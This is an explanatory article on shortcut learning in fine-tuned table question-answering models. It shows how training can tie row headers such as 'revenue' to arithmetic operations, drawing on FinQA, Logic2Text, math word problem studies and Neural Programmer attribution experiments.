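# Shortcut learning in table reasoning: how fine-tuned language models tie headers to arithmetic operations

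## How language models answer numerical questions about tables

Numerical question answering over tables means computing a number from a table to answer a question in ordinary language. For example, an analyst might give a language model a page from a company's annual report and ask by what percentage sales grew. The model has to find the right cells, choose the right arithmetic and carry it out. Researchers often build systems for this task by training a general-purpose language model further on a few thousand worked examples, a process called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

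Fine-tuned models often do well on tables like the ones in their training data and less well on others. One suspected reason is shortcut learning. During fine-tuning the model may form a link between a name in the table, such as "revenue", and an operation, such as percentage change. The name then settles the operation, whatever the question asks. A very small table is enough to show the problem:

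| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| revenue | 100 | 120 |

If a table lists revenue of 100 for one year and 120 for the next, the answer to "What was the percentage change in revenue?" is (120 − 100) / 100 = 0.2, or 20%. The answer to "What was total revenue over the two years?" is 120 + 100 = 220. A model that has tied "revenue" to percentage change answers 0.2 to both questions, and questions about percentage change alone would not reveal the error.

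### Turning a table into text

A table has two dimensions, but a language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The table must therefore first be converted to text, a step called serialisation. Wu, Ritter and Xu (2025), in *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs*, survey serialisation methods and warn that they often lose structural information. The most common format is Markdown, which puts each row on a line and separates the cells with vertical bars. According to *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), Markdown is readable and needs fewer tokens than the alternatives, while HTML and LaTeX may keep more of the structure.

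In the printed revenue table, 120 is to the right of "revenue" and directly below "2020". When the row is written as a line of text such as "revenue | 100 | 120", the number is still close to its row name, but linking it to 2020 requires counting positions and matching them with an earlier line.

In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) tested how the order in which a table is written out affects three small models' accuracy on a simple lookup. The models had to find the row with a given value in one column and return that row's value in another. Every table had 256 cells and was written out twice, once row by row and once column by column with each column's name beside its values. On tall tables of 64 rows and 4 columns, accuracy was 42.3 to 54.0 percentage points higher when the table was written row by row. On wide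 tables of 4 rows and 64 columns, it was 35.0 to 59.0 points higher when the table was written column by column. When one of the models was given the wide tables row by row, its errors mostly involved the wrong column. Its answer came from the correct row 69.0% of the time and from the correct column only 4.0% of the time.

The study used artificial tables filled with random strings, and larger models may do better. Still, it shows that a model has to reconstruct relations that a human reader sees at a glance. A name such as "revenue", by contrast, enters the model's input exactly as it appears on the page. This gives some reason to expect models to rely more on names than on layout, although Ma and colleagues did not test that.

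Here, "header" means the name of a column or a row. In a database, the names of quantities are usually at the top of columns. Financial tables tend to have years along the top and quantities such as "revenue" or "operating cash flow" down the left side, so in the financial examples "header" mostly means a row name.

### Writing a program

Most of the fine-tuned systems at issue here do not write the answer itself. They write a program, a short sequence of operations on table values, and a separate piece of software executes it. The correct programs for the two revenue questions are:

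- percentage change: `subtract(120, 100), divide(#0, 100)`, which gives 0.2
- total: `add(120, 100)`, which gives 220

The symbol #0 stands for the result of the first step, #1 for the result of the second, and so on. Since the software does the arithmetic, a wrong answer suggests that the model chose the wrong operation or the wrong numbers. The program also shows which operation the model chose, and researchers need this information to test for a link between headers and operations.

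The notation comes from *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which uses ten operations chosen after consulting financial experts. Six work on numbers: add, subtract, multiply, divide, exp (raising to a power) and greater (a comparison). The other four take the name of a row and return its sum, average, maximum or minimum. Division makes up 45.29% of the operations in the data and subtraction 28.20%, because financial analysis often involves ratios and changes. Addition makes up 14.98%. Most programs are short, with 59.10% having one step and 32.71% having two.

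### FinQA and its pipeline

The dataset, also called FinQA, remains a standard test in this field. It holds 8,281 questions about the earnings reports of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Eleven finance professionals wrote the questions and, for each one, a program that answers it. They also marked the table rows and sentences that contain the necessary information. About 62% of the questions need only the table, 23% only the surrounding text, and 14% both. Chen and colleagues left out tables with more than 20 rows or complicated nested headers, so the dataset's tables are simpler than those in real filings and average about six rows.

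The system works in two stages. A page can exceed 2,000 tokens, which is too long for the language models it uses, so a retriever first selects the relevant parts. A template turns each table row into a sentence. For the small table above, it would give "the revenue of 2019 is 100; the revenue of 2020 is 120". A classifier built on BERT, an early pretrained language model, then scores each row and each sentence of text for relevance to the question. The three with the highest scores go on to the second stage. In tests, these three contained 89.66% of the facts the annotators had marked.

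In the second stage, the generator writes the program one token at a time. Each token is a number or row name from the retrieved material, an operation name or fixed constant, or a reference to an earlier result, such as #0. A filter blocks any token that would break the notation's grammar, so every output is a well-formed program, though it may be the wrong one.

The best version of this system, which used the language model RoBERTa-large in the generator, got the correct final number on 61.24% of the test questions. Two outside finance professionals averaged 91.16% on a sample of 200. When Chen and colleagues gave the generator the facts that the annotators had marked, instead of the retriever's output, the score rose to 70.00%. Perfect retrieval would therefore have closed less than a third of the gap between the system and the experts, which suggests that most of the difficulty lay in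 writing the program.

A system that treats each table row as a separate sentence can lose track of what the numbers refer to, as one published error shows. A company's table listed its tax positions for 2013 and, further down, for 2014. Each part had a row for increases in the current period, with almost the same name, and the amounts were 27,229 for 2013 and 53,818 for 2014. Only a row's position in the table showed which year it belonged to, and the template that turned rows into sentences left that out. Asked for the net change in 2014, the system subtracted one year's increase from the other's. The correct program adds the increase for 2014, the decrease for 2014 and a figure from the text. The error came partly from missing accounting knowledge, as Chen and colleagues point out, and partly from the loss of table structure, the relations between cells, rows and columns that determine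 what each number stands for.

Newer work has kept this design and changed the generator. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Numerical Reasoning in Table Data through Operation Sketches and Self-Supervised Learning*, use the same kind of retriever with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. Their prompt starts with an instruction to return only the program. The question comes next, followed by the retrieved rows and sentences. Only the program's tokens count towards the training error. Fine-tuning therefore rewards the right program equally whether the model got it from the wording of the question, the layout, or one familiar row name.

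### Two measures of accuracy

Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the final number is correct. Program accuracy is the share for which the predicted program matches the reference program. The two are usually close (the best system of 2021 scored 61.24% and 58.86%, respectively), but the answer to a single question can be right by either measure and wrong by the other.

A model can produce the right number with the wrong program. One FinQA question asks for the percentage change in the total fair value of a company's non-vested shares (shares promised to employees who do not yet own them outright). The table lists 762 shares valued at 42 each for 2009, and 713 shares valued at 42 each for 2010. The reference program multiplies shares by value for each year and then calculates the percentage change. The model's program, `subtract(713, 762), divide(#0, 762)`, leaves out the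 value per share. Because that value is 42 in both years, it cancels out, and both programs give about −6.4%. The model's output is therefore correct under execution accuracy but incorrect under program accuracy. If the value per share had risen to 45 in 2010, the correct answer would have been a gain of about 0.3%, but the model's program would still have given −6.4%.

A correct program can also be marked wrong. If the reference program for total revenue is `add(120, 100)`, then `table-sum(revenue)` also gives 220 but does not match the reference. How often this happens depends on how strict the comparison is. Chen and colleagues replace the numbers with symbols and check whether the two programs are mathematically equivalent, so they accept `add(100, 120)`, while Cho and colleagues reject it because they require identical text. Program accuracies from the two papers are therefore not directly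 comparable.

Much current work scores only the final number. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses FinQA but compares the model's answer with the reference result and doesn't ask for a program. Part of the reason is that models no longer need to write a program to answer correctly. In 2021, a version of the FinQA system that generated the answer directly got 0.30% right. *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) lists 31 models, most of them general-purpose, that got between 71.0% and 82.7% of final answers right on FinQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, and GPT-5.4 scored 80.3%. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to flaws in the test itself. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) reports unsolvable problems, ambiguous wording and incorrect reference answers in a group of public financial test sets, one of which derives from FinQA. Final numbers are also less useful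 for studying headers, because a wrong number often doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong operation or the wrong cell.

### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right output in the training data but fails when the cue changes and the task stays the same. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the general account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where stars appear and nothing useful about their shape.

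The shape rule and the position rule both fit every training picture and every test picture from the same source, so a model would get the same score on an ordinary test set whichever rule it learned. Similarly, if nine out of ten test questions about revenue asked for percentage change, a model that always computed percentage change would get 90% of them right.

Three signs together point to a shortcut:

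1. The model is accurate on familiar data.
2. Its accuracy falls when the cue changes and the task stays the same.
3. Its errors follow the cue.

Of these signs, errors that follow the cue are the best evidence of a shortcut. Accuracy can fall for many reasons, and a confused model makes many kinds of mistakes, but a model that relies on a shortcut should make one particular kind. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep, and a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. Language models show the same behaviour. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, review work on natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Fine-tuned models tend to answer "contradiction"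 when a word such as "no" or "never" appears.

In table reasoning, the header is the suspected cue, and the predicted mistake is to use the operation that usually goes with it. In the revenue example, the model would answer 0.2 when the question asks for the total. Another test is to rename the row in both the table and the question while keeping the requested calculation the same. Cho and colleagues changed "Revenue Growth" to "Tensile Strength", a measure of how much pull a material can withstand before it breaks, and found lower accuracy on tables with such changes. If the revenue row becomes "tensile strength", the percentage change is still `subtract(120, 100), divide(#0, 100)` and the total is still `add(120, 100)`. Working this out requires no engineering knowledge, but a name such as "return on equity" could require financial knowledge because it stands for a formula.

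## How fine-tuning ties a header to an operation

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that it gives higher probability to the correct programs in the training data. This strengthens the model's reliance on any part of the input that helps predict the next piece of the program, which can include a header. The procedure contains no rule about revenue, percentages or table layout.

### What the training loss rewards

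At each step of writing a program, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training loss measures how little probability went to the correct tokens. For a program with tokens w₀ to wₙ, a question Q, a table T and accompanying text E, the loss is

L = − Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎, T, E, Q)

where w₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before wₜ. During training these come from the reference program, even if the model would have written something else. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A correct token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 nats to the loss, one with 0.5 adds 0.693, and one with 0.1 adds 2.303.

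Only the program's tokens count towards the loss, and the model may use the question and the table to predict them. The loss on the number tokens rewards finding the right cells, but the loss on the operation token rewards predicting the right word, however the model does it.

In a simplified model, the program must begin with either `subtract` (for a percentage change) or `add` (for a total), and each feature of the input has a weight. The weights of the features present in an example add up to a score z, and the probability of `subtract` is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). After each example, training changes the weights of its features in proportion to the error, y − p, where y is 1 if the correct token is `subtract` and 0 if it is `add`.

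If the example asks for the percentage change in revenue, the phrase "percentage change" and the header "revenue" get the same increase. So does the year 2019, if it appears in the table. Over many examples, the changes build up for features that occur more often with one operation than the other, and cancel out for features that occur equally often with both, such as the year. The changes don't depend on whether a feature determines the operation or merely accompanies it. A language model combines features in far more complicated ways, but the error at its output has the same form.

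### A worked example with invented figures

Imagine 1,000 training questions, half about revenue and half about restructuring costs. The figures are invented:

| Header | Percentage change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| revenue | 450 | 50 |
| restructuring costs | 50 | 450 |

Each operation is correct 500 times, so a predictor with no cue can do no better than give each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats per question. A predictor given only the header assigns the usual operation a probability of 0.9. That operation is correct 90% of the time, so the average loss is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325 nats, less than half the loss without a cue.

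The same predictor does much worse when the headers change:

| Test questions | Accuracy | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pairing as in training | 90% | 0.325 |
| Headers absent from training | 50% | 0.693 |
| Pairing reversed | 10% | 2.08 |

The model's accuracy falls back to chance when the headers are unfamiliar. When the pairing of headers and operations is reversed, the model is confidently wrong nine times out of ten, which raises its loss to three times that of guessing.

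The 100 exceptions in the training data correct this only weakly, even though a predictor that reads the question gets them right. Before training, every example has an error of 0.5, so the 1,000 examples together push the model towards the wording of the question with a force of 500. Once the model has learned the header, the 900 ordinary examples have an error of 0.1 each and the 100 exceptions have an error of 0.9 each. Each group contributes 90, so the combined push is now 180, a little over a third of what it was. If the header had been right 99% of the time, the push would have dropped to about 20.

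The exceptions do not stop the model from relying on the header either. The two groups of examples push the header's weight in opposite directions with equal force, 90 against 90, so their effects cancel out. That weight begins to fall only once the model has started to use the question. Cho and colleagues train for ten passes over the same data, so the model may also fit the exceptions by memorising individual examples from their company names or unusual numbers.

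The example overstates how much a model would rely on the header if every question were this plain. "Percentage change" and "total" are easy to recognise and always indicate the right operation, so a real model would probably learn them quickly. A model is more likely to rely on the header when the question's wording is harder to use. The FinQA question about tax positions, for instance, used the phrase "net change", which suggests subtraction, but the correct program added three amounts.

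### Where the correlation comes from

The people who write training questions don't choose operations at random. *Investigating the Robustness of Natural Language Generation from Logical Forms* (Liu, Gan and colleagues, 2022) describes the result with a causal graph. Its task, Logic2Text, is the reverse of question answering. The model receives a table and a logical form (a formula that picks out a fact in the table) and writes a sentence stating that fact.

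One of their tables lists ice hockey games with the date, the score and the attendance. The expression `argmax { all_rows ; attendance }` selects the game with the highest attendance, and `argmax { all_rows ; date }` selects the latest game. Both are valid, but Liu and colleagues suggest that the annotators who write the examples would rather describe the biggest crowd than the most recent date. The training data therefore contain many examples that pair `argmax` with "attendance".

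The graph has three nodes: the annotators' preference (U), the logical form (L) and the sentence (Y). An arrow runs from L to Y because the sentence should express the logical form, which is the relation the model is meant to learn. Arrows also run from U to L and Y because the preference affects both. L and Y are therefore also connected through U, along a path called a backdoor path in causal analysis (L ← U → Y). Under U, at least one operator occurs much more often with a particular header than with other headers.

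Liu and colleagues assume this preference. They treat U as unobserved and do not measure what annotators like to write about. *ROBUT* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a study of how well table models cope with altered tables and questions, offers some indirect support. It reports that answers in WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables, often came from the first three or last two rows. Annotators evidently favoured some parts of a table, though this finding concerns rows and not the pairing of headers with operations.

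The graph explains why the correlation is in the data. It does not by itself explain why a model would use it, because the logical form is enough to determine the fact, however rare the form may be. The loss supplies that part of the explanation. Consider the form for "the latest game drew 15,081 attendance":

`eq { hop { argmax { all_rows ; date } ; attendance } ; 15081 }`

Here `argmax` applies to the date, and `hop` then looks up the attendance in the selected row. But in most training examples that contained both `argmax` and "attendance", the right sentence was about the highest attendance. A model that relies on which words appear and ignores the brackets therefore has a low training loss but gets this example wrong. Liu and colleagues found that models did much worse on forms altered in this way, and they used the graph to design changes to training.

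The same explanation fits financial questions with small changes. In FinQA, finance professionals chose which row to ask about and what to ask, so their habits affected both the header in the question and the operation in the program. Some of those habits reflect what investors want to know, such as how fast revenue grew. The association between header and operation may therefore hold in other financial datasets, and a header can be useful evidence when a question is vague. Relying on the header can cause errors when someone asks an unusual question about a familiar row, or when the table comes from another field.

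### Words in the question that trigger operations

The wording of a question may also trigger an operation. In WikiTableQuestions, counting questions usually start with "how many". Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuned models are likely to make mistakes when this is changed to "what is the quantity of", although the question still asks for a count. They give no separate score for this change. In a broader test, annotators reworded questions without changing their meaning, looking for versions that would change a small table model's answer. Four other fine-tuned models lost between 2.8 and 5.6 percentage points on these questions. That drop is modest for a test designed to cause errors, and it combines every kind of rewording.

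Arithmetic word problems provide more detailed evidence. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) built a model that averages its representations of the words, so it has no information about their order. It still solved 77.9% of the problems in MAWPS and 51.2% of those in ASDiv-A, two standard collections. When the researchers looked at which words the model weighted most, they found that it typically relied on a single word.

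In one problem, John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses. The question is how many letters he delivered. The model put all its weight on "every" and correctly multiplied 3 by 8. In a changed version, John delivers 24 letters in all, and the question is how many houses he visited. The model again put all its weight on "every" and multiplied 3 by 24, giving 72 houses instead of 8. One would expect this error from a model that uses "every" as a shortcut for multiplication. Patel and colleagues add that other models trained on these problems may not work the same way.

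They also tested ordinary models by deleting the question and leaving only the story. The best model, trained on complete problems, fell from 88.7% to 77.7% on MAWPS and from 82.2% to 64.4% on ASDiv-A. Always giving the most common type of equation would have scored 17.7% and 21.2%. The suspected problem with headers is similar, since a header, like the story, describes quantities without saying what to calculate. But a person could often guess the missing question too. If Jack has 8 pens and gives 3 away, the next sentence will probably ask how many he has left. The scores therefore show that the story is enough to solve most of these problems, but not how much the models use the question when they have it.

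In *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, Newcomb and Kalita (2022) removed words from math word problems and found that their solver could still get the right answer when the remaining text was nonsense. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) describes a similar shortcut among schoolchildren called "direct translation", in which they turn the numbers and keywords straight into an equation without picturing the situation.

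A phrase such as "how many" is part of the request and usually a good guide to what is being asked. A header names the quantity but does not specify the operation. Using either cue can lower the loss during fine-tuning, and a question about a table normally contains both, so it matters which one the model learns to rely on.

### Which of two cues a model adopts

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a real case with the same 90/10 split as the invented example. In MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, 90% of the training examples in which the two sentences shared their words had the label "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. After fine-tuning on this data, a model based on BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer". Yet other researchers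 had recovered information about who does what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy, so the model did not use a better cue that was available to it.

Lovering and colleagues propose that whether a model learns a shortcut during fine-tuning depends on how easily the pretrained model can extract each cue and how much evidence against the shortcut the fine-tuning data contain. They measure ease of extraction by training a classifier to detect the cue and recording how quickly its errors disappear.

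Their clearest test used sequences of ten numbers and a small network with no pretraining. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. In one version, the correct rule was whether the sequence contained a 1, which was as easy to detect as the shortcut, and the network learned it when only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. In another version, the rule was whether the first number equalled the last, and the network failed even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut. They then fine-tuned pretrained models, including BERT, T5 and GPT-2, on generated sentences, and how easily each cue could be extracted again helped predict which one the models used. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same bias for models trained with rewards.

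Spotting the word "revenue" in a table resembles spotting a 2 in a sequence. Working out which year a number belongs to is more like comparing the first number in the sequence with the last, because it depends on a relation between positions. If these comparisons hold, headers should have an advantage over table structure, but a smaller one over a plain phrase such as "percentage change".

Theoretical work from 2026 examines how the competition develops during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a small network whose correct answer depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither input alone helps predict it. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the correct answer except in a fraction λ of cases. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If λ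 is small enough, the network's accuracy on the exceptions tends to zero, even with enough data to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar result about early training for a different simplified model, provided the shortcut is frequent and strong.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also calculate how fast the correct rule grows once the shortcut is in place, using an idealised version with a single neuron. The rate is 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. For λ = 0.1, the factor 2λ(1 − λ) is 0.18, which is the push of 180 per 1,000 questions in the invented example. The full rate is about 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so learning is much slower when exceptions are rarer. The rate never reaches zero, and in simulations with enough exceptions the full network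 learned the correct rule but also kept the shortcut, in separate neurons. A table model might likewise learn to read questions and still link "revenue" to percentage change.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give an estimate of when a learner should switch. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data, with a fixed cost for describing the rule and a further cost for every example the rule predicts badly. A simple shortcut wins on a small dataset. A better but more complicated rule wins when

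number of examples × extra loss per example > extra cost of the better rule

In the invented example, the header rule's extra loss is 0.325 nats, or 0.47 bits, per question. If a rule based on the question took 1,000 more bits to describe (also an invented figure), its lower loss would make up for the longer description after about 2,100 examples. If the header were right 99% of the time, this would take about 12,400 examples.

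Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that classified handwritten digits. Colour was the shortcut in some runs, and hidden watermarks were a more complicated cue in others. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The researchers expect pretraining to help, because a model that already has the parts of a better rule can learn it more easily. But more data do not always help. In the watermark runs, large datasets made the networks rely less on the digit's shape, because the watermarks predicted the training labels better. If vague questions make the header informative, more financial training data could likewise strengthen a model's use of headers.

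These theoretical results don't come from large language models, and experiments on such models give less tidy results. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a misleading pattern. Accuracy was often lower at 90%, but in an arithmetic task where the pattern restricted correct answers to between 1 and 5, supervised fine-tuning sometimes gave better results at 90% than at 10%. In the arithmetic tasks, it also scored below two methods that learn from comparisons or ratings of good and bad answers, and the researchers consider it more open to shortcuts there. Most of the patterns were in the answers, such as a word that every correct solution contained, so the study doesn't directly test a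 cue like a header. It does show that the percentage of biased examples alone isn't enough to predict a model's behaviour.

### One training example per operation pattern

Cho and colleagues tested how much a model learns about operations from supervised fine-tuning on very little data. They trained their model on one example of each operation pattern, meaning a combination of operations such as a subtraction followed by a division. The examples came from a part of FinQA with 3,944 training questions that need only the table. Program accuracy on the test questions was 18.97%, compared with 66.41% after training on half of the data and 68.72% after training on all of it.

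So the model did not learn to use an operation reliably from a single demonstration, as one would expect if headers and operations were easily confused. When the only example of a pattern is about revenue, the word "revenue" predicts the operation as well as the wording of the question does.

But the test does not show that headers caused the errors. The training set was far smaller, so the model also had less practice in choosing cells and writing the notation, and a mistake in either lowers program accuracy. Using one example per pattern also makes rare patterns as common as frequent ones, which removes useful information about what the test questions usually require. To test whether headers were the cause, one could train the model on several examples of each pattern with different headers and compare the result with training on the same number of examples that repeat one header.

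Cho and colleagues' system, TaNOS, reached 66.79% with the same single example per pattern. But it had already trained on automatically generated table questions, and with each question it received a short formula naming the operations. Its score therefore can't show that a model can learn to choose an operation from one example. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset scored high, but the test questions come from the same source as the training questions, so that score doesn't show that more examples stop a model from relying on headers.

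## Direct evidence that headers trigger operations

A test score doesn't show why a model chose an operation. More direct evidence would show a model choosing an operation because a certain header is in the table, whatever the question, or using a familiar pair of header and operation when its input contains a different one. In 2018, a team that included Google researchers traced the operations chosen by an early table network to column names. In 2022, Liu and colleagues broke up familiar pairs of headers and operations in Logic2Text and examined the sentences that models wrote.

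### A network that chooses operations and columns

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues studied Neural Programmer, a network that predates fine-tuned language models (*Did the Model Understand the Question?*, 2018). Neelakantan, Le and colleagues had trained it from scratch on about 10,000 questions from WikiTableQuestions (*Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*, 2016). The training data gave the correct answers but no programs, so the network had to find programs that produced them. It answered 34.2% of the test questions correctly, close to the best result at the time.

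Neural Programmer works in four steps. At each step it picks one of 15 operations and one column, and it keeps track of which rows are currently selected. Five of the operations matter here:

- `reset` selects all the rows, and also fills steps the network doesn't need.
- `prev` moves the selection up by one row. Applied to a full table, it selects every row except the last.
- `max` keeps the row with the highest value in the chosen column.
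- `first` keeps the top row of the current selection.
- `print` returns what the selected rows contain in the chosen column.

The program `reset, reset, max, print` returns the nation with the most gold medals when `max` uses the "gold" column and `print` uses the "nation" column.

Column names can influence the choice of operation through the network's memory. After each step, the network updates this memory with the operation and column it just picked, and the memory then helps determine the next operation. Cell contents cannot influence the choice this way, although the network receives a signal when a cell matches words in the question.

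### Integrated gradients

To find out which words led to an operation, Mudrakarta and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients. It compares the real input x with a baseline x′, an input chosen to carry no information. If F is the probability of a certain operation, the contribution of the i-th part of the input is

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α rises from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The derivative measures how strongly F responds to the i-th part at each point along this line, and the integral averages these responses. The contributions of all the parts add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in probability.

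The simplified model from the account of fine-tuning illustrates the method. It adds up weights to get a score z and gives `subtract` the probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose "revenue" has a weight of 2 and "percentage change" a weight of 1. The probability of `subtract` is 0.5 with neither present and 0.953 with both. The method divides the increase of 0.453 in proportion to the weights, so the header "revenue" gets 0.302 and the phrase "percentage change" gets 0.151.

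The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline keeps the header and omits only the phrase, adding the phrase raises the probability from 0.881 to 0.953. The whole increase of 0.072 is then attributed to the phrase and none to the header, although the header's weight is still twice the phrase's.

Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question as their baseline and left the table in place. Their attributions measure what the question adds, because the baseline already includes any influence the table has by itself.

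Even so, one of their examples shows a column name influencing the network's choice of operations. Asked which nation earned the most gold medals, the network chose `reset, prev, first, print`. This program took the top row rather than finding the highest number, and it gave the right answer only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals.

The question raised the probability of `first` from almost 0 to almost 1, mostly because of the column name "gold" and its match in the question. "Gold" contributed 0.98, and a separate input that marks matches between the question and the column names contributed 1.96. The word "most", which asks for a maximum, contributed −0.62, so it made `first` less likely. With the smaller contributions of the other words, the total was 0.99.

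The tendency to take the top row lowers the network's accuracy when tables are altered. The network scored 33.5% on the original validation questions and 23% on a version with changes to the tables, including reordered rows.

### The program a table produces without a question

Neural Programmer returns a program even when the question is empty. Mudrakarta and colleagues call this the table's default program. Any difference between the default programs of two tables must therefore come from the tables.

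They list default programs for 320 tables. There are only 20 different ones, and the two most common account for 177 of the tables. The researchers then used integrated gradients to find the column names that contributed most to each program:

| Default program | Number of tables | Column names with the most influence |
|---|---|---|
| `reset, reset, max, print` | 109 | date, position, points, name, competition, notes, no, year, venue |
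| `reset, prev, max, print` | 68 | rank, total, bronze, gold, silver, nation, name, date, no |

The names in the first row are typical of sports results, and those in the second of medal tables. The programs differ only in that the medal tables trigger `prev`, which removes the last row before the network finds the maximum.

That is often a good idea, as a small invented table shows:

| rank | nation | gold |
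|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norway | 9 |
| 2 | Canada | 6 |
| 3 | Japan | 4 |
| | total | 19 |

If the network searched all four rows for the most gold medals, it would return "total", because 19 is the highest number. If it removes the last row before searching, it returns Norway, the right answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest that the network learned to remove the last row from medal tables like this one in its training data.

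If the table has no total row, `prev` removes Japan instead. The answer to "Which nation won the most gold medals?" is still Norway, so this question doesn't reveal the problem. But if the question asks for the fewest gold medals and the network still applies `prev`, the answer will be Canada. The column names "gold", "silver" and "bronze" are the same in both tables, so a network that responds to them cannot detect whether the last row is a total or a nation.

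When the network did receive a question, an average of 36.9% of the operations it selected matched the table's default program. Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that the network relies significantly on the table. But the percentage is only a rough measure of that reliance, because some questions require the default operation. For a question about the highest score, `max` is correct whether the question or the headers led the network to choose it.

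The differences between default programs are stronger evidence. They show that the table affects the choice of operation, and given the network's design, it can plausibly do so only through the column names. The design also explains why all 20 default programs start with `reset`. The network hasn't selected a column at the first step, so without a question it has no information about the table.

It is less certain which names are responsible, because that part of the finding rests on the attributions. For words in the question, Mudrakarta and colleagues checked the attributions by changing the input. They put "in not a lot of words", a phrase built from words with high attributions for irrelevant operations, in front of every question, and accuracy fell from 33.5% to 20.6%. "Do you know", whose words had low attributions, reduced it only to 31.2%. Four phrases like the first, used as prefixes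 and suffixes, together reduced accuracy to 3.3%.

They report no such check for column names. One could rename "gold", "silver" and "bronze", leave the question empty and see whether `prev` disappears from the program.

Neural Programmer is also very different from an eight-billion-parameter language model. It learned what column names mean from a small dataset, and it replaced any word that occurred fewer than ten times in the training data with a single "unknown" symbol. The study shows that a network trained on table questions can learn to choose operations from headers, but it doesn't show how often a fine-tuned language model does so.

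### Logical forms with an unfamiliar pairing

Liu and colleagues more directly tested language models fine-tuned to put the logical forms of Logic2Text into words. They suspected that these models had learned to associate `argmax` with headers such as "attendance".

They took examples from the development and test sets and rewrote the logical forms by hand so that an operation applied to a header it rarely accompanies. The tables stayed the same. One original form, about an ice hockey team's season, was

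`eq { hop { argmax { all_rows ; attendance } ; date } ; november 17 }`

It means that the game with the highest attendance took place on November 17. The altered form, about the attendance at the latest game, was

`eq { hop { argmax { all_rows ; date } ; attendance } ; 15081 }`

The researchers wrote a new reference sentence for each altered form and produced 809 of these counterfactual samples in all.

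The researchers chose "date" so that both forms would contain `argmax`, "attendance" and "date", and only the arrangement would show which header `argmax` applies to. GPT-2, an early language model they had fine-tuned on the ordinary training data, failed to distinguish the two forms. For the altered form, it wrote "the game with the highest attendance was the game played in 2005".

Liu and colleagues used two automatic measures. BLEC is the share of outputs that contain the operations and numbers in the logical form. They introduced BLEC*, which also requires the headers:

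BLEC = (number of sentences with the right operations and numbers) / (number of samples)

BLEC* = (number of sentences with the right operations, numbers and headers) / (number of samples)

In another example, the logical form meant that the game with the highest score had an attendance of 5,032, but GPT-2 wrote that the highest attendance was 5,032. The sentence should pass BLEC because it has the right number and "highest" is a normal way to express `argmax`. It fails BLEC* because "score" is missing.

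The researchers also checked 100 outputs from each test set by hand and counted those that were consistent with the logical form. The results for GPT-2 and T5, another pretrained language model, were:

| Model | Measure | Standard test set | Counterfactual samples | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | BLEC* | 61.17 | 28.18 | 54% |
| GPT-2 | BLEC | 83.52 | 58.96 | 29% |
| GPT-2 | Human check | 71 | 31 | 56% |
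| T5 | BLEC* | 71.61 | 41.78 | 42% |
| T5 | BLEC | 88.00 | 70.58 | 20% |
| T5 | Human check | 83 | 41 | 51% |

The human check is the most trustworthy of the three, because BLEC* only checks for matching words. The reference sentence "the latest game drew 15081 attendance" is correct but doesn't contain the word "date", so a strict search for the header would reject it. Altered forms that use "date" could therefore score lower for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. Human readers, who don't have this problem, found falls of 40 and 42 points. With samples of 100, chance could account for about 13 points in either direction, so the decline is too large to be explained by chance alone.

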